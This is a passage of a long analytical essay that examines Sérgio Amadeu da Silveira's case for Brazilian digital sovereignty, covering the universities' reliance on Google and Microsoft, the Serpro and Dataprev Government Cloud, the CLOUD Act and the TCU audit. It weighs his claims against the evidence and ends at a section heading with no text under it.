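# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira's case for digital sovereignty in Brazil and the Global South

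## Who Silveira is and what he argues

Sergio Amadeu da Silveira, usually called Sérgio Amadeu in the Brazilian press, is a Brazilian political scientist at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC) in greater São Paulo. He is a longtime campaigner for free software, which is licensed so that anyone can run, study, change and share it. He is also a leading advocate in Brazil of digital sovereignty, roughly the idea that a country should be able to decide which digital technologies it develops and uses. He argues that Brazil's governments, courts and universities have handed their data, and with it control over the country's technology, to a few US "Big Tech" companies, mainly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. He wants the state to build public infrastructure to regain that control.

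Silveira came to digital sovereignty by studying the control and regulation of the internet, the subject of the master's dissertation he defended in 2000. According to his CV on the site of CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, he coordinated electronic government for the city of São Paulo from 2001 to 2003 and was president of the National Institute of Information Technology, a federal agency, from February 2003 to September 2005. He also coordinated the first federal committee for the adoption of free software during President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's first government.

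In those years he argued for free software largely on the grounds of cost. In *un battle over open source software* (2005), he said the government was paying Microsoft about 1,200 reais, then some $500, for every workstation. Officials expected to save about $120 million a year by switching. Brazzil, a news magazine, also reported him as saying that mastery of free software could make Brazil one of the world's major technological powers. He wanted a presidential decree to bring free software into the whole federal administration, and Lula studied a draft, but it never became law. In an interview for the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 9*, part of a series on digital sovereignty in Latin America, Silveira says the decree displeased part of the government, including the ministers Antonio Palocci and Luiz Fernando Furlan. He left the government and returned to research,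 and he has argued ever since that the obstacle to digital sovereignty lies as much within Brazilian governments, including left-wing ones, as in Silicon Valley.

### A definition borrowed from peasants

In *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade*, Silveira (2025) defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to define, develop and choose how to use digital technologies in the interests of the state and, more broadly, of society and its communities, without outside forces being able to prevent it. A country that is legally free to use any software but can build none does not meet this definition.

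Silveira models digital sovereignty on food sovereignty. In *Índice de soberania digital*, Silveira and Xiong (2025) trace that term to Via Campesina, a peasant movement that coined it in 1996 for the right of communities to decide what to plant, eat and sell, regardless of what big food corporations prefer. Applied to computing, the analogy means that communities hold sovereignty alongside the state. On this reading, a ministry that forced everyone onto one national platform would not deliver digital sovereignty. Silveira accordingly sympathises with Brazil's homeless workers' movement, the MTST, which speaks of "popular digital sovereignty".

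Data sovereignty is one part of digital sovereignty. Silveira says in the interview that society should decide which data anyone may create, for what purposes, and how people may use them.

The Brazilian Association of Software Companies (ABES), which counts Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Amazon among its participants, advocates a different, "competitive" digital sovereignty, in which local firms develop technology integrated with global ecosystems. Silveira reads this as a proposal to keep Brazil subordinate under a flattering name. Their positions are a little closer than his polemic makes them sound, since he asks only for "a minimum level of technological autonomy" and concedes that the public administration has no immediate alternative to Big Tech. But he rejects letting the suppliers set that minimum.

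### From neutral tools to dependence

Silveira's argument starts from the claim that technology is not neutral. He complains that senior Brazilian officials treat technology only as a means, while the United States also pursues it as an end. He offers two kinds of evidence, which he tends not to distinguish. First, technology confers power. A quadratic equation may look apolitical, but very fast calculation is one reason Washington tries to keep advanced chips from China. Second, designs reflect their designers' choices. A search engine ranks links by criteria that people picked, and Uber rewards and penalises drivers by rules that its managers wrote. His case for sovereignty needs only the point about power, while the point about designers' choices matters more for his further idea that different cultures could build different technologies.

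Next, Silveira treats data as a form of capital. Silveira and Xiong use "capital" in the ordinary economic sense of resources used to produce other goods and services. Companies use data and algorithms to create new services and more data. Data are also the raw material of today's AI. The colonial comparison needs some care, because copying a Brazilian database to Virginia leaves the original in Brazil, while shipping gold abroad removes it. Silveira (2020) partly acknowledges this, writing that data are obviously not natural resources and that someone must first design a device that turns an action into a number. His concern is better described as a loss of learning and income. Whoever processes the data gets the better product, and the country where people generated the data becomes a customer for it.

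Silveira's best example is SouGov, a mobile app that the federal government gave its employees and pensioners, more than a million people, to manage payslips, holidays and leave. IBM supplied the app's help chat. In *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados?*, Silveira quotes the terms of use, under which IBM stored the conversations so that its Watson system could learn from them. The Brazilian state was therefore helping to train a US company's language software in Portuguese, and he complains that nobody had thought of giving the job to a group of Brazilian universities.

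He generalises from this that Brazilians can no longer decide what happens to data once they go to Big Tech's data centres. This is the weakest step in his argument as he states it, because a customer who rents storage and computing power over the internet (the "cloud") signs a contract, which can forbid the provider to train on the data or even to look at them. SouGov's terms allowed the provider to learn from the data, but in many of his other examples he shows only that a US company stores them.

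Silveira answers this in his chapter of Cassino, Souza and Silveira's 2021 book *Colonialismo de dados*, where he calls trust in such contracts a kind of faith. He argues that the contracts are very complex, that the courts of a rich country tend to protect its own corporations, and that corporations cheat. His examples are Volkswagen, which rigged the software in its cars, and Google, whose Street View vehicles secretly collected passwords and emails from home Wi-Fi networks. These cases show that large companies break rules, but neither involved data that a government had stored with a provider under contract. The stronger reason for doubt is that US law can compel US providers to hand over data held abroad, whatever the terms of their contracts with customers.

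Silveira argues that Brazil exports raw data and buys back information and algorithmic services. In 2020 he said that the digital colony lacks the mother country's technology, so it gives up raw material in exchange for processed material.

Silveira argues that the state keeps accepting this trade because of what he calls neoliberal management, under which it is expected to buy the best product at the lowest price and never to build slowly what a corporation can deliver at once. Each purchase looks sensible at the time, but local teams never get the practice they need, so they are still not ready when the next project comes. He concludes that the more Brazil modernises without a data policy and sovereign infrastructure, the more dependent it becomes.

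Silveira opens his 2021 chapter with a cloud contract between Microsoft and the São Paulo state court, the largest in the country. In February 2019 the court announced that it would move its case files to Microsoft's cloud under a contract worth 1.32 billion reais, awarded without a tender. It expected its fixed annual costs to be 40% lower after five years. The National Council of Justice blocked the deal, mainly because Brazil's courts were supposed to be converging on a single case-management system. Silveira is struck that hardly anyone discussed the sensitive data of millions of litigants, or whether the same money could have paid Brazilian firms and research centres to do the work. He calls such matters "non-questions", and he is persuasive that they went unasked. But he gives no cost estimate or timetable for a Brazilian system to compare with the court's projected 40% saving, so readers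 cannot tell whether the same money would have been enough.

### "Actually existing AI"

AI makes digital sovereignty more important because it favours those who already have the data and the machines. Silveira prefers the term "actually existing artificial intelligence" because he wants to remove what he regards as mystification. AI, he writes, is a colossal structure of data centres, powerful computers, algorithms and gigantic databases, not an app. He calls it a "megamachine", a term the American historian Lewis Mumford used for large authoritarian technical systems.

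The figures Silveira gave in August 2025 describe models that were already some years old. He cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 10,000 to 25,000 specialised Nvidia chips over three to six months, using ten to thirteen trillion tokens (fragments of text), at a cost of at least $63 million. GPT-3 had cost more than $4 million. He uses Stanford's yearly AI Index to show the shift from universities to companies. Academia released most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 industry produced 32 and academia three. In 2023 industry produced 51, academia 15 and the two jointly 21. He also cites a Synergy Research Group survey, which found that the number of "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, doubled between 2019 and 2024 to 1,136, with 54% in the United States, 16% in China and 15% in Europe.

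Silveira concludes that few countries can afford to train models of this size, but his own numbers do not fully support this. He puts the São Paulo court's contract at about $300 million, several times his minimum estimate of $63 million for training GPT-4. That estimate leaves out the work of building a laboratory and a data centre. The comparison still suggests that Brazil's problem was less a lack of money than what public bodies chose to buy with it, which fits his political argument better than his economic one.

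In the same article he wrote that AI had no general capacity and that existing systems performed only the specific tasks people had trained them for. That was already a poor description of ChatGPT in 2025, and it does not describe the models of late 2026, when a single model can write software, do advanced mathematics and carry out long pieces of office work. His point about ownership does not depend on this claim. If one system can do many kinds of work, whoever owns the computing power it runs on has influence over more of the economy than the owner of a narrow tool would.

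### Colonialism or imperialism?

Silveira does not think this is peculiar to Brazil. He places it in the tradition of dependency theory, a Latin American school of thought which explains the poverty of poor countries by the terms on which they take part in the world economy. In the older division of labour they sold raw materials and bought manufactures. In the one he describes they supply data and consumers, while a few rich countries and China invent the technology and sell the services. Latin America also pays out far more in royalties on intellectual property than it receives. To convey the scale, he notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook together took in $899 billion in 2019, equal to 48.8% of Brazil's GDP and twice Argentina's. (GDP counts only value added and revenue does not, so the comparison flatters the companies.)

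What to call the arrangement is a matter of dispute, and his book chapter on colonialism and imperialism goes through three candidates:

| Term | Proposed by | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital colonialism | Michael Kwet | Foreign control over the creation and distribution of digital technology and its infrastructure |
| Data colonialism | Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias | The conversion of daily life into data for profit, in every society |
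| Platform imperialism | Dal Yong Jin | Unequal interdependence between the West, above all the United States, and other countries |

Silveira uses the term "data colonialism", but he has what he calls a strong objection to Couldry and Mejias's version, which describes a process that covers the planet. He accepts that platforms collect data in much the same way in Uruguay and Japan, but argues that to call this colonialism planetary, they would have to show that its effects are the same everywhere and say who the coloniser is. He thinks the effects differ once storage and processing are considered, because South Americans' data flow north but North Americans' and Europeans' data do not flow south. A 2018 French government report described France and Europe as "cybercolonies" in many respects, but Silveira replies that Europe's position is still far from that of South America or Africa. He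 therefore uses the term more narrowly, to describe a process that also, and principally, impoverishes peripheral countries.

For Silveira, the advantage of the term "platform imperialism" is that it covers states as well as companies. It can also include China, which he says Jin himself left out. In 2018 the Chinese firm Didi Chuxing bought the Brazilian ride-hailing app 99, with its 300,000 drivers and 14 million users. Silveira does not choose among the three notions, and he grants that how well they fit remains controversial. The chapter ends by listing facts that any term would have to cover, including the concentration of hosting in US clouds and the delivery of pupils' school records to companies that make their money from personal data. Other Brazilians have been less hesitant to choose a term. Deivison Faustino, interviewed in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations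 6* (2026), has written a book with Walter Lippold titled *Colonialismo digital*, which draws on the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon.

### Is Brazil a digital colony?

Silveira closed his 2020 article by calling Brazil one big digital colony. Kenzo Soares, a scholar of platforms who has worked in Brazil's Congress and its science ministry, argues in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 7* that Brazil is "not a complete digital colony" in the way other countries of the Global South are. He points to Petrobras, the state-owned oil company, which he says has the largest supercomputer in the Global South devoted entirely to AI, and to researchers and engineers who work at the state of the art. Brazilian technicians also built Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. He thinks Brazil lacks capital and a state willing to make policy.

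Soares adds that Brazil has power over its neighbours, which the colonial picture leaves out. He says almost 70% of Latin America's main platforms worth over a billion dollars are headquartered in Brazil and are expanding across the region. Brazilian intelligence agents spied on Paraguayan officials during negotiations over tariffs for the two countries' shared hydroelectric plant.

Soares and Silveira largely agree about how dependent Brazil is now. Soares reports that the science ministry held its meetings on Microsoft Teams and that Petrobras departments exchanged information through it, while Silveira counts Pix as a success of public infrastructure. They disagree about what these facts mean, and Silveira's texts suggest a reply to Soares. Silveira follows the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who distinguished colonialism, a political structure that has ended, from coloniality, the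 ways of thinking that outlast it. "Brazil is sovereign," Silveira says in his own interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, but coloniality survives in its culture, and many left-wing managers identify with the coloniser. Soares's supercomputer would then support Silveira's argument, because officials buy from Microsoft even though Brazil has the means to do otherwise.

This reply defends the thesis by changing it. "Colony" now describes only the habits of the people who do the buying, rather than Brazil's legal position or technical ability, and it does not help explain Paraguay. The revised thesis is also harder to test, because an official who chooses Microsoft because he cannot imagine a Brazilian alternative signs the same contract as one who chooses it because it is cheaper and works right away. Telling them apart would require knowing what else was on offer at the time, and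 at what price.

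## Universities and schools on Google and Microsoft

Silveira's complaint is easiest to check at public universities, because anyone with a computer can look up which company handles their email. Silveira (2024) wrote that more than 70% of Brazilian universities had handed their email, discussion lists and file storage to Google and Microsoft. They usually adopted a whole package, now called Google Workspace for Education or Microsoft 365, that also includes office software, video calls and tools for running classes.

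He attributes this mainly to cost. Universities struggle to maintain and update their own systems, he told Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, so free email and storage are very attractive to them. He also blames neoliberal management, which he thinks has kept the Ministry of Education from setting up a data centre in Brazil. Brazilian researchers could have used the data there under Brazilian law, supervised by an ethics committee.

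A change in the law probably contributed to the migration too. In November 2013, after Edward Snowden exposed US electronic spying, President Dilma Rousseff decreed that federal bodies must get their data networks, email and storage from other federal bodies or state-owned companies. The decree covered federal universities but not state ones. President Michel Temer repealed it in December 2018. Cruz, Saraiva and Amiel, in *Coletando dados sobre o Capitalismo de Vigilância nas instituições públicas*, count the repeal among the causes of the migration, along with budget cuts, run-down IT departments and the many staff and students who were already using the companies' tools on their own.

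### Counting the email servers

Silveira takes his figures from the Observatório Educação Vigiada, a self-described activist research group that publishes its data and code. The group uses a public directory that lists which machine accepts mail for each domain. When someone writes to an address ending in usp.br, which belongs to the University of São Paulo, the sender's system consults this directory. In 2019 it listed a machine at google.com, although the address still looked like the university's own. The group wrote a short program that looks up a long list of domains and searches the results for words such as "google" and "outlook".

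Cruz, Saraiva and Amiel first ran this count in 2019 and found 47 of 104 public universities on Google or Microsoft. The most recent dated count is from 10 April 2024, when Cruz, Diniz and colleagues looked up 154 Brazilian domains for *Mapeamento da plataformização da educação pública superior* (2024). Google handled email for 114 of them (74%), Microsoft for 14 (9%), and the other 26 (17%) used something else.

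Silveira and Xiong cite this count but swap the last two figures, so that Microsoft appears to have 26. The two companies together had 83% of the domains, not the 91% that the article implies. The article also describes the 154 domains as universities, but the list includes federal institutes, which are technical colleges that also award degrees, and some institutions appear more than once. Silveira's own university, UFABC, is listed twice, once for its student email, which is on Microsoft, and once for its main domain, which is on its own server. These errors do not affect his main point, but swapping the figures nearly halves the number of institutions shown as using neither company.

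Undated slides by Cruz, in *Educação Vigiada*, break down a list of the same size by type of institution and add the state education departments. The table compares this count with the first.

| Share of email domains on Google or Microsoft | Cruz, Saraiva and Amiel (2019) | Cruz (undated) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal universities | 22% | 70% |
| State universities | 80% | 86% |
| Federal institutes | not counted | 85% |
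| State education departments | not counted | 75% |

Nearly all the change was in the federal universities. The second list has 70 federal university domains, up from 64 in 2019, but the six extra domains cannot explain the jump. Even if all six used Google, about two-thirds of the rest would still use Google or Microsoft. The timing fits the repeal of Rousseff's decree, the budget cuts of 2019 and the rush into remote teaching during the pandemic, but these counts cannot distinguish among these possible causes.

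Email hosting is only a proxy for universities' wider agreements with Google and Microsoft. To test it, Amiel, Pezzo and colleagues (2021), in *Os modos de adesão e a abrangência do capitalismo de vigilância*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 30 federal universities and institutes in nine randomly chosen states, and received most of the answers in late 2019. Twenty-three institutions had signed up with at least one company, 12 of them with Google only, two with Microsoft only and nine with both. The email lookup had missed several, because a university can keep its staff's email on its own server and use Google for its students' email. The Federal University of Rio de Janeiro had agreements with both companies but said it ran all its own email. Email counts therefore tend to understate how many institutions have signed up, and they do not show how much of its work each institution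 does on the companies' systems.

The same observatory's figures for other countries show that tight budgets cannot be the whole explanation. In Tanzania, which is much poorer than Brazil, a government agency handled email for 45% of the public higher-education domains that Cruz and colleagues found. In Tunisia, a mostly state-owned telephone company handled 74%. Half of Argentina's domains and 85% of Uruguay's were outside Google and Microsoft, and nearly all the Latin American domains outside those two companies ran on the institutions' own servers. This supports Silveira's view that governments have a choice, but the figures do not show how well these services work or what they cost.

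### The advice from RNP

Silveira also blames RNP, the national education and research network, a non-profit organisation tied to several federal ministries. In *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* he writes that RNP's policy between 2018 and 2022 was to advise public universities to host their data with Big Tech cloud providers. He cites no document for this, but RNP's publications support much of his claim. In a presentation, RNP (2020) described itself as a broker between universities and suppliers, offering packages from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its report on its 2022 forum was headlined *More than a choice, the cloud is a necessity, industry experts say*.

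RNP accredited Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Huawei for its cloud service, NasNuvens, saying that all four met its criteria for security, privacy, availability and compliance, and that prices would fall as universities bought more. Participants at an event it held for university IT managers reported better service, less time spent on maintenance and unlimited disk space, according to RNP's *IT managers have leading role in the third edition*. RNP was also following government policy, since the Ministry of the Economy had instructed federal bodies in 2019 to prefer the cloud to their own infrastructure.

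It is fair to say that RNP promoted these providers, but less clear that its advice caused many of the moves. By mid-2019, 80% of the state universities were already on Google or Microsoft. Of the 30 federal institutions that Amiel and colleagues asked, only four named RNP as an intermediary, while eight said they had simply signed up online.

### Schools and the university admissions system

State education departments made similar agreements. Eight of the nine that Amiel and colleagues approached had one with Google, Microsoft or both, and the ninth, Sergipe, reported only a pilot project. The departments in Ceará, Sergipe and Rio Grande do Sul kept their own email on their own servers, so they evidently could run an email service, but their pupils' accounts ran on Google.

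Pernambuco supplied a cooperation agreement between Google and the national council of state education secretaries. Its work plan aimed to spread the use of Google's applications among schoolteachers and to train 324 educators to use them, along with Google's Chromebook laptops. Teachers would also evaluate the software in writing. Even without looking at anyone's files, Google would gain from the free service by getting feedback on its products and a large group of people accustomed to them.

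Silveira's most alarming claim about schools is that the performance records of Brazil's adolescents are stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The case he described to Congresso em Foco is narrower than this suggests and concerns SiSU, the system through which applicants use their national secondary-school exam scores to compete for places at public universities. He said RNP had advised the ministry to store the SiSU data abroad with Microsoft because Microsoft could handle more traffic at lower cost.

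*O caso Microsoft e SISU* (Costa, 2024), a law dissertation, reconstructs the case from official documents. SiSU ran on the ministry's own servers until 2019, when heavy traffic caused well-publicised failures. The system is busy for only about 12 days a year, so the ministry wanted capacity that could grow for those days and shrink afterwards. RNP hired a reseller, Westcon, to move SiSU to Azure for the 2020 admissions. The ministry did not ask applicants for consent, since Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, exempts public bodies that need the data to carry out public policy.

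The contract barred Westcon from using confidential information for any other purpose and required it to impose the same secrecy on anyone with whom it shared the information. SiSU is thus quite different from SouGov, the government staff app whose terms let IBM's software learn from the conversations. Costa could not tell from the documents where Microsoft processed the data, so they do not confirm Silveira's statement that the data went abroad. She still concludes that data colonialism was implicitly present, but she reaches that conclusion by interpreting the documents through the theory. The documents themselves describe a ministry renting computers for its busiest fortnight, which is one of the best reasons to use a cloud. Silveira could reply that a public data centre shared by many agencies would also handle such peaks, but nobody had built one in time for the 2020 admissions.

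For Silveira, an app in the state of Paraná that takes school attendance by facial recognition shows where such systems lead.

### What the institutions agreed to

Most universities negotiated very little. The Federal University of Ceará said it had no formal contract with Microsoft, because anyone with an institutional address could request the free version of Office 365 by email. Only two of the 30 institutions in the freedom-of-information study clearly indicated that they had a contract. Others seemed unsure what they had agreed to. The Federal University of Pernambuco first replied that it had no legal instrument with either company, but said in another answer that it had an agreement with Google. Amiel and colleagues point out that accepting the standard terms online binds an institution too, and they doubt that lawyers had reviewed those terms.

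The terms are hard to read. Iniciativa Educação Aberta's *Relatório Educação, Dados e Plataformas* devotes 27 pages to Google's terms of use and privacy policy for education. Marta Kanashiro, who studied the University of Campinas's agreement with Google, compared its documents to a Russian doll because each one refers the reader to another. The Federal Institute of Sergipe required the parents of students under 18 to agree to the companies' terms and to a US children's privacy law that has no force in Brazil.

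None of this shows that the terms are bad for users. The Federal University of São Carlos defended its choice by citing both companies' security certificates and compliance with European, US and Canadian privacy laws. But those laws do not protect Brazilians, and Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, was not yet in force, so the university was relying on rules it had not written and could not enforce.

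The case for the services themselves is stronger. Cruz, Saraiva and Amiel, who strongly oppose these agreements, concede that the services are reliable, good and low-cost, which helps universities when budgets are unpredictable. The Federal Institute of Ceará already had an email service from Serpro, one of the federal government's two data-processing companies, but was unhappy with it. The service cost 11,000 reais a month, and the institute's lawyers stressed economy and efficiency when they considered a move to Google. This example is awkward for Silveira because the institute had tried the national option first.

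Google's free storage did not stay unlimited. Congresso em Foco reported that Google had begun to charge for what was supposed to be free, and RNP later listed a limit of 100 terabytes for Google's education package. Shared among 40,000 accounts, that would be 2.5 gigabytes each, less than many people keep on their phones. A university with more data than that has to delete files, pay, or move years of work elsewhere. It could move to Microsoft's free plan, but it would be just as exposed to the next change of terms. This is the best evidence for Silveira's warning about dependence, and it holds even if no one has misused any data.

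### The harms Silveira alleges

His other warnings go further beyond the evidence. He writes that Brazilian universities no longer have nationally controlled repositories for their research. The email counts cannot support this, because they do not show where laboratories keep their data, or even in which country Google and Microsoft store the email. Silveira and Xiong have a stronger case when they say that two US companies now act as intermediaries between the researchers, students and teachers of most of the country's main universities. Someone could learn a good deal about a research project from a record of who writes to whom, without opening any messages.

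Snowden's disclosures and the reach of US law make Silveira's worry about US surveillance reasonable. But neither he nor the observatory documents a case in which US authorities read a Brazilian university's email.

His claim that Brazilians' data train US companies' AI has the same gap. SouGov's terms showed that this can happen. For the universities, the observatory's program identifies only the company that receives the mail, and the freedom-of-information answers establish only that agreements exist. Neither shows that Google or Microsoft reads the messages or trains models on them. The question is hard to settle from outside because the companies are secretive. An observatory researcher told IHU (2023) that the companies do not talk about their business model, and that the group had to write its own software to learn which institutions had signed up.

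Silveira's claim about the loss of technical skill is more plausible, but incomplete. He argues that reliance on foreign products cuts off Brazilians' inventiveness. CGI.br's *Educação em um cenário de plataformização e de economia de dados* describes the reverse process in schools, where low investment and budget cuts have left education systems without in-house development and support teams, so they turn to outside services. Both can be true, and each would make the other worse. Some of the largest federal universities, including those of Rio de Janeiro, Minas Gerais and Rio Grande do Sul, still received email on their own servers in April 2024, so the skill has not disappeared, but a small institute in the interior would have a much harder time rebuilding it.

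## The federal government's cloud

Unlike a small institute, the federal government owns large data centres and employs people to run them. Its two state-owned data-processing companies are Serpro, whose oldest work is for the tax authorities, and Dataprev, which grew out of the social security system. Silveira sees them as an advantage that Chile and Argentina lack, but he thinks their managers have turned them into dealers for Big Tech. The best test of his charge is the Government Cloud (Nuvem de Governo), which the two companies run for federal bodies.

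### Foreign technology in Brazilian data centres

In October 2023 the Ministry of Management issued Portaria 5.950, an ordinance on how federal bodies may buy cloud services. It allows only public bodies or state-owned companies to manage the Government Cloud. *Desafios Estruturais da Nuvem de Governo para a Autonomia Tecnológica* (Viana and Albuquerque, 2026) lists the information that must stay there, including anything under tax, banking, commercial or police secrecy. But a federal body's own digital governance committee can decide otherwise.

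The ordinance also requires federal bodies to keep their cloud data in data centres on Brazilian soil, as Serpro explained when it launched the service. Silveira overlooks this in his 2025 article in *Diálogos multilaterais*, where he writes that Brazil does not require even government data to stay in the country. However, the ordinance binds only the federal executive, not the states or the courts.

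The ministry, Serpro and Dataprev signed agreements in 2024 to offer the service to federal bodies, according to Serpro's *Governo Federal avança na construção da soberania digital nacional*. According to a Serpro timeline, the service began operating in 2025 with technology from Huawei and Google "under 100% Serpro management". By September 2026 Serpro was also running systems from Oracle and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

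A cloud provider normally keeps its machines in its own data centres. For the Government Cloud, the provider supplies a smaller version of its system, which one of two state companies, Serpro or Dataprev, installs in its own building. A ministry then rents computing power from the state company and gets many of the tools it would get from Google or Amazon.

These Government Cloud systems depend on their makers to different degrees. AWS Outposts extends Amazon's cloud and relies on a connection to it for management. Google sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, designed to work without a connection to Google or the internet. Serpro has trained staff on that version, partly in the United States.

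Even an air-gapped system leaves Serpro reliant on its supplier in the long run. Viana and Albuquerque point out that exclusive public management does not give the state control of the technology. Serpro can decide who logs in and where the data are stored, but the supplier writes the software, sets the licence terms and chooses when to stop supporting an old version. The ministry does not promise to end this reliance. In slides from May 2025, Roncaratti (2025) defined a sovereign cloud as one with "a lower risk" of outside control and foreign access, and credited the wording to Gartner, a US consultancy.

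Viana and Albuquerque note that the government now forbids cloud providers to use federal bodies' information to improve their AI. This is an improvement on a point that matters to Silveira. The terms of SouGov, the government staff app, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

### Serpro as a reseller

In his interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, Silveira says that Serpro "operates as a broker, a reseller for Amazon, Oracle, and Microsoft". "Broker" is also the official term. When the Presidency of the Republic bought cloud services in 2026, the Secretaria de Administração's *Termo de Referência 32/2026* (2026) specified a multicloud integrator, adding "Cloud Broker" in English in brackets. The Presidency then signed *Contrato nº 27/2026* with Serpro.

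Serpro acted as a broker when the FNDE, the federal fund that finances basic education, obtained Foundry, a data-analysis platform made by the US company Palantir. The 2023 agreement was worth 21.66 million reais, and the purchase went through AWS's online marketplace. In July 2026 the FNDE announced that it would begin to phase Foundry out. In October it signed another contract with Serpro, for 65.16 million reais, covering cloud services, software and access to marketplaces. Queiroz (2026), in *FNDE anunciou saída da Palantir, mas fechou novo contrato*, found no public confirmation that Palantir had stopped providing the service.

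Dataprev is moving in a similar direction. *Dataprev amplia terceirização de TI e IA, mas deixa fiscalização sem esclarecimentos* (Queiroz, November 2026) describes a scheme that lets private firms develop and maintain federal systems, including AI. To take part, a firm needs accreditation from one of six foreign suppliers: Oracle, AWS, Google Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Salesforce or ServiceNow. The scheme may well give Brazilian programmers work, but it rewards them for learning those suppliers' products.

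Silveira's word "reseller" fits Serpro well when it arranges commercial cloud services such as Amazon's for ministries. It fits the Government Cloud less well, because Serpro runs those machines in its own building. Silveira tends to treat the two services as one, and so misses a difference in who can access the data, for example between a tax database on a system Serpro operates and a ministry's files in Amazon's ordinary cloud.

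The way the government buys these services is a bigger problem than the resale itself. Federal bodies can hire a state-owned company directly, and that company can choose certain commercial partners without an ordinary competitive tender. A foreign product can therefore reach a ministry without anyone comparing it with a Brazilian alternative. A column in Congresso em Foco objected to Serpro's agreements on these grounds, and the dispute reached the science committee of the Chamber of Deputies. *Soberania digital*, a November 2026 article on the Brazilian news site Capital Digital, adds that confidentiality clauses can hide how much each supplier receives and what guarantees it gave. Silveira complained of "non-questions" about the São Paulo court's contract with Microsoft, and the law makes it easy to leave such questions unasked in federal purchases.

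Viana and Albuquerque cite an estimate that Brazil's public sector spent at least 23 billion reais on foreign technology between 2014 and 2025. That figure covers much more than the cloud, and it does not show what a Brazilian substitute would have cost.

Silveira also objects to the name "Sovereign Cloud", which he says large corporations launched as a product, installing data centres in Brazil but keeping control of the data, the operation and the revenue. Serpro's account contradicts him on the operation of the Government Cloud, though the suppliers do keep part of the revenue and control of their technology. He is right that "sovereign" has become a selling point. On 2 December 2026 the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits federal spending, lifted its block on a deal between Serpro and MeetKai Brasil, the local arm of a Californian company, to develop and sell a "sovereign" AI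 platform. Queiroz (2026), in *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*, reports expected revenue of 31.4 million reais over five years. The court is still investigating a complaint from WideLabs, a competitor that could still take over the business.

### What the CLOUD Act compels

Silveira denies that these clouds are sovereign mainly on legal grounds. He argues that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, extends US jurisdiction to the whole planet, so it does not matter where a provider keeps its machines. In *Diálogos multilaterais* he goes further, writing that the Act makes it possible to block machines and systems wherever they are.

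The Act is narrower than that. It requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are abroad. The authorities must use legal process, and to get the contents of emails and files they generally need a judge's warrant in a criminal investigation. A provider can contest an order, but the Act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law applies only to countries that have signed an agreement with Washington. Brazil had no such agreement when Silveira gave his interview in November 2025. The Act does not let the United States switch off a computer or suspend a customer's service.

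The CLOUD Act is also only part of Brazil's exposure to US surveillance. The spying that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 relied on separate intelligence powers, which did not require a warrant for each foreign target. Silveira's argument about secrecy would be stronger if it relied less on the Act.

Whether a company has Government Cloud data to disclose depends largely on what "control" means. If Microsoft stores a ministry's email in its own data centre, it clearly has data to hand over, whether the centre is in Virginia or São Paulo. If Serpro runs an air-gapped Google system that Google cannot log in to, Google may have nothing to disclose. AWS Outposts is harder to classify because Amazon still helps manage it.

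The Act also has little bearing on Huawei, which Silveira omits from his list of the companies behind Serpro's and Dataprev's products. A Chinese supplier gives Brazil some protection against pressure from Washington, but China's own intelligence law obliges companies to assist the state.

Silveira supports his reading with Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025. By his account, senators asked whether software and data on the company's computers in France would be subject only to the French authorities, and Microsoft's representative said no. Silveira concludes, "If it is like this in France, it is no different in Brazil."

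On 10 June a Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The rapporteur in fact asked a more specific question, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. Carniaux said that he could not guarantee it, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

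Silveira therefore reports Carniaux's "no" correctly but changes the question he was answering. Carniaux was talking about the disclosure of data, and he did not say that Washington could control software or machines in France. Silveira also leaves out the second half of the answer. The admission is still serious, because a government that keeps secret files needs a guarantee and not just a good record. But it concerned data that Microsoft itself holds, so it applies much more readily to the commercial clouds that Serpro resells than to systems that Serpro runs.

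### The audit court's ruling and the encryption keys

The TCU examined the Government Cloud in ruling 1.380/2026. According to Capital Digital, the TCU looked at products from Google, Oracle, Huawei and AWS and found that they differed in autonomy and technological dependence. It identified weaknesses in national sovereignty, governance and the continuity of public services. It also said that under some foreign suppliers' contract terms, other countries' authorities might be able to issue orders concerning information the suppliers hold.

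Capital Digital highlights AWS Outposts, which both Serpro and Dataprev use. Some of its management and operating functions depend on components outside the Brazilian installation, so an engineer on site in Brasília may still need Amazon's systems elsewhere to change how it works.

The court ordered Serpro and Dataprev to draw up plans for at least two data centres per supplier, in different places. This would protect public services against a fire or a long power cut. It would not protect them if a supplier withdrew support from both sites at once, and it would probably mean buying more of each supplier's equipment. The ruling supports much of Silveira's diagnosis, but this order could deepen the dependence he complains about.

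Serpro replies that its environments are subject to Brazilian law and that its technology partners have no direct access to protected data. The first point is true, but a US supplier can be subject to both Brazilian and US law. The second point matters more because, if it is correct, it removes the most obvious way for a supplier to comply with a foreign order.

Encryption could make that protection much stronger. Encrypted files are unreadable without a key, a long secret number. If Serpro keeps the keys in tamper-resistant hardware that the supplier cannot access, a supplier ordered to hand over files could provide only encrypted ones. If the supplier holds the keys, or can obtain them through its management software, encryption gives little protection against such an order. Capital Digital treats the ownership of the keys as an open question in the current contracts.

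Encryption keys have limits, too. A computer usually has to decrypt data to work on them, so whoever writes and updates the software that runs it could in principle add a way to copy the data. Records of who used which service, and when, may also remain readable. And keys don't help if a supplier stops providing the service.

### How a cut-off might happen

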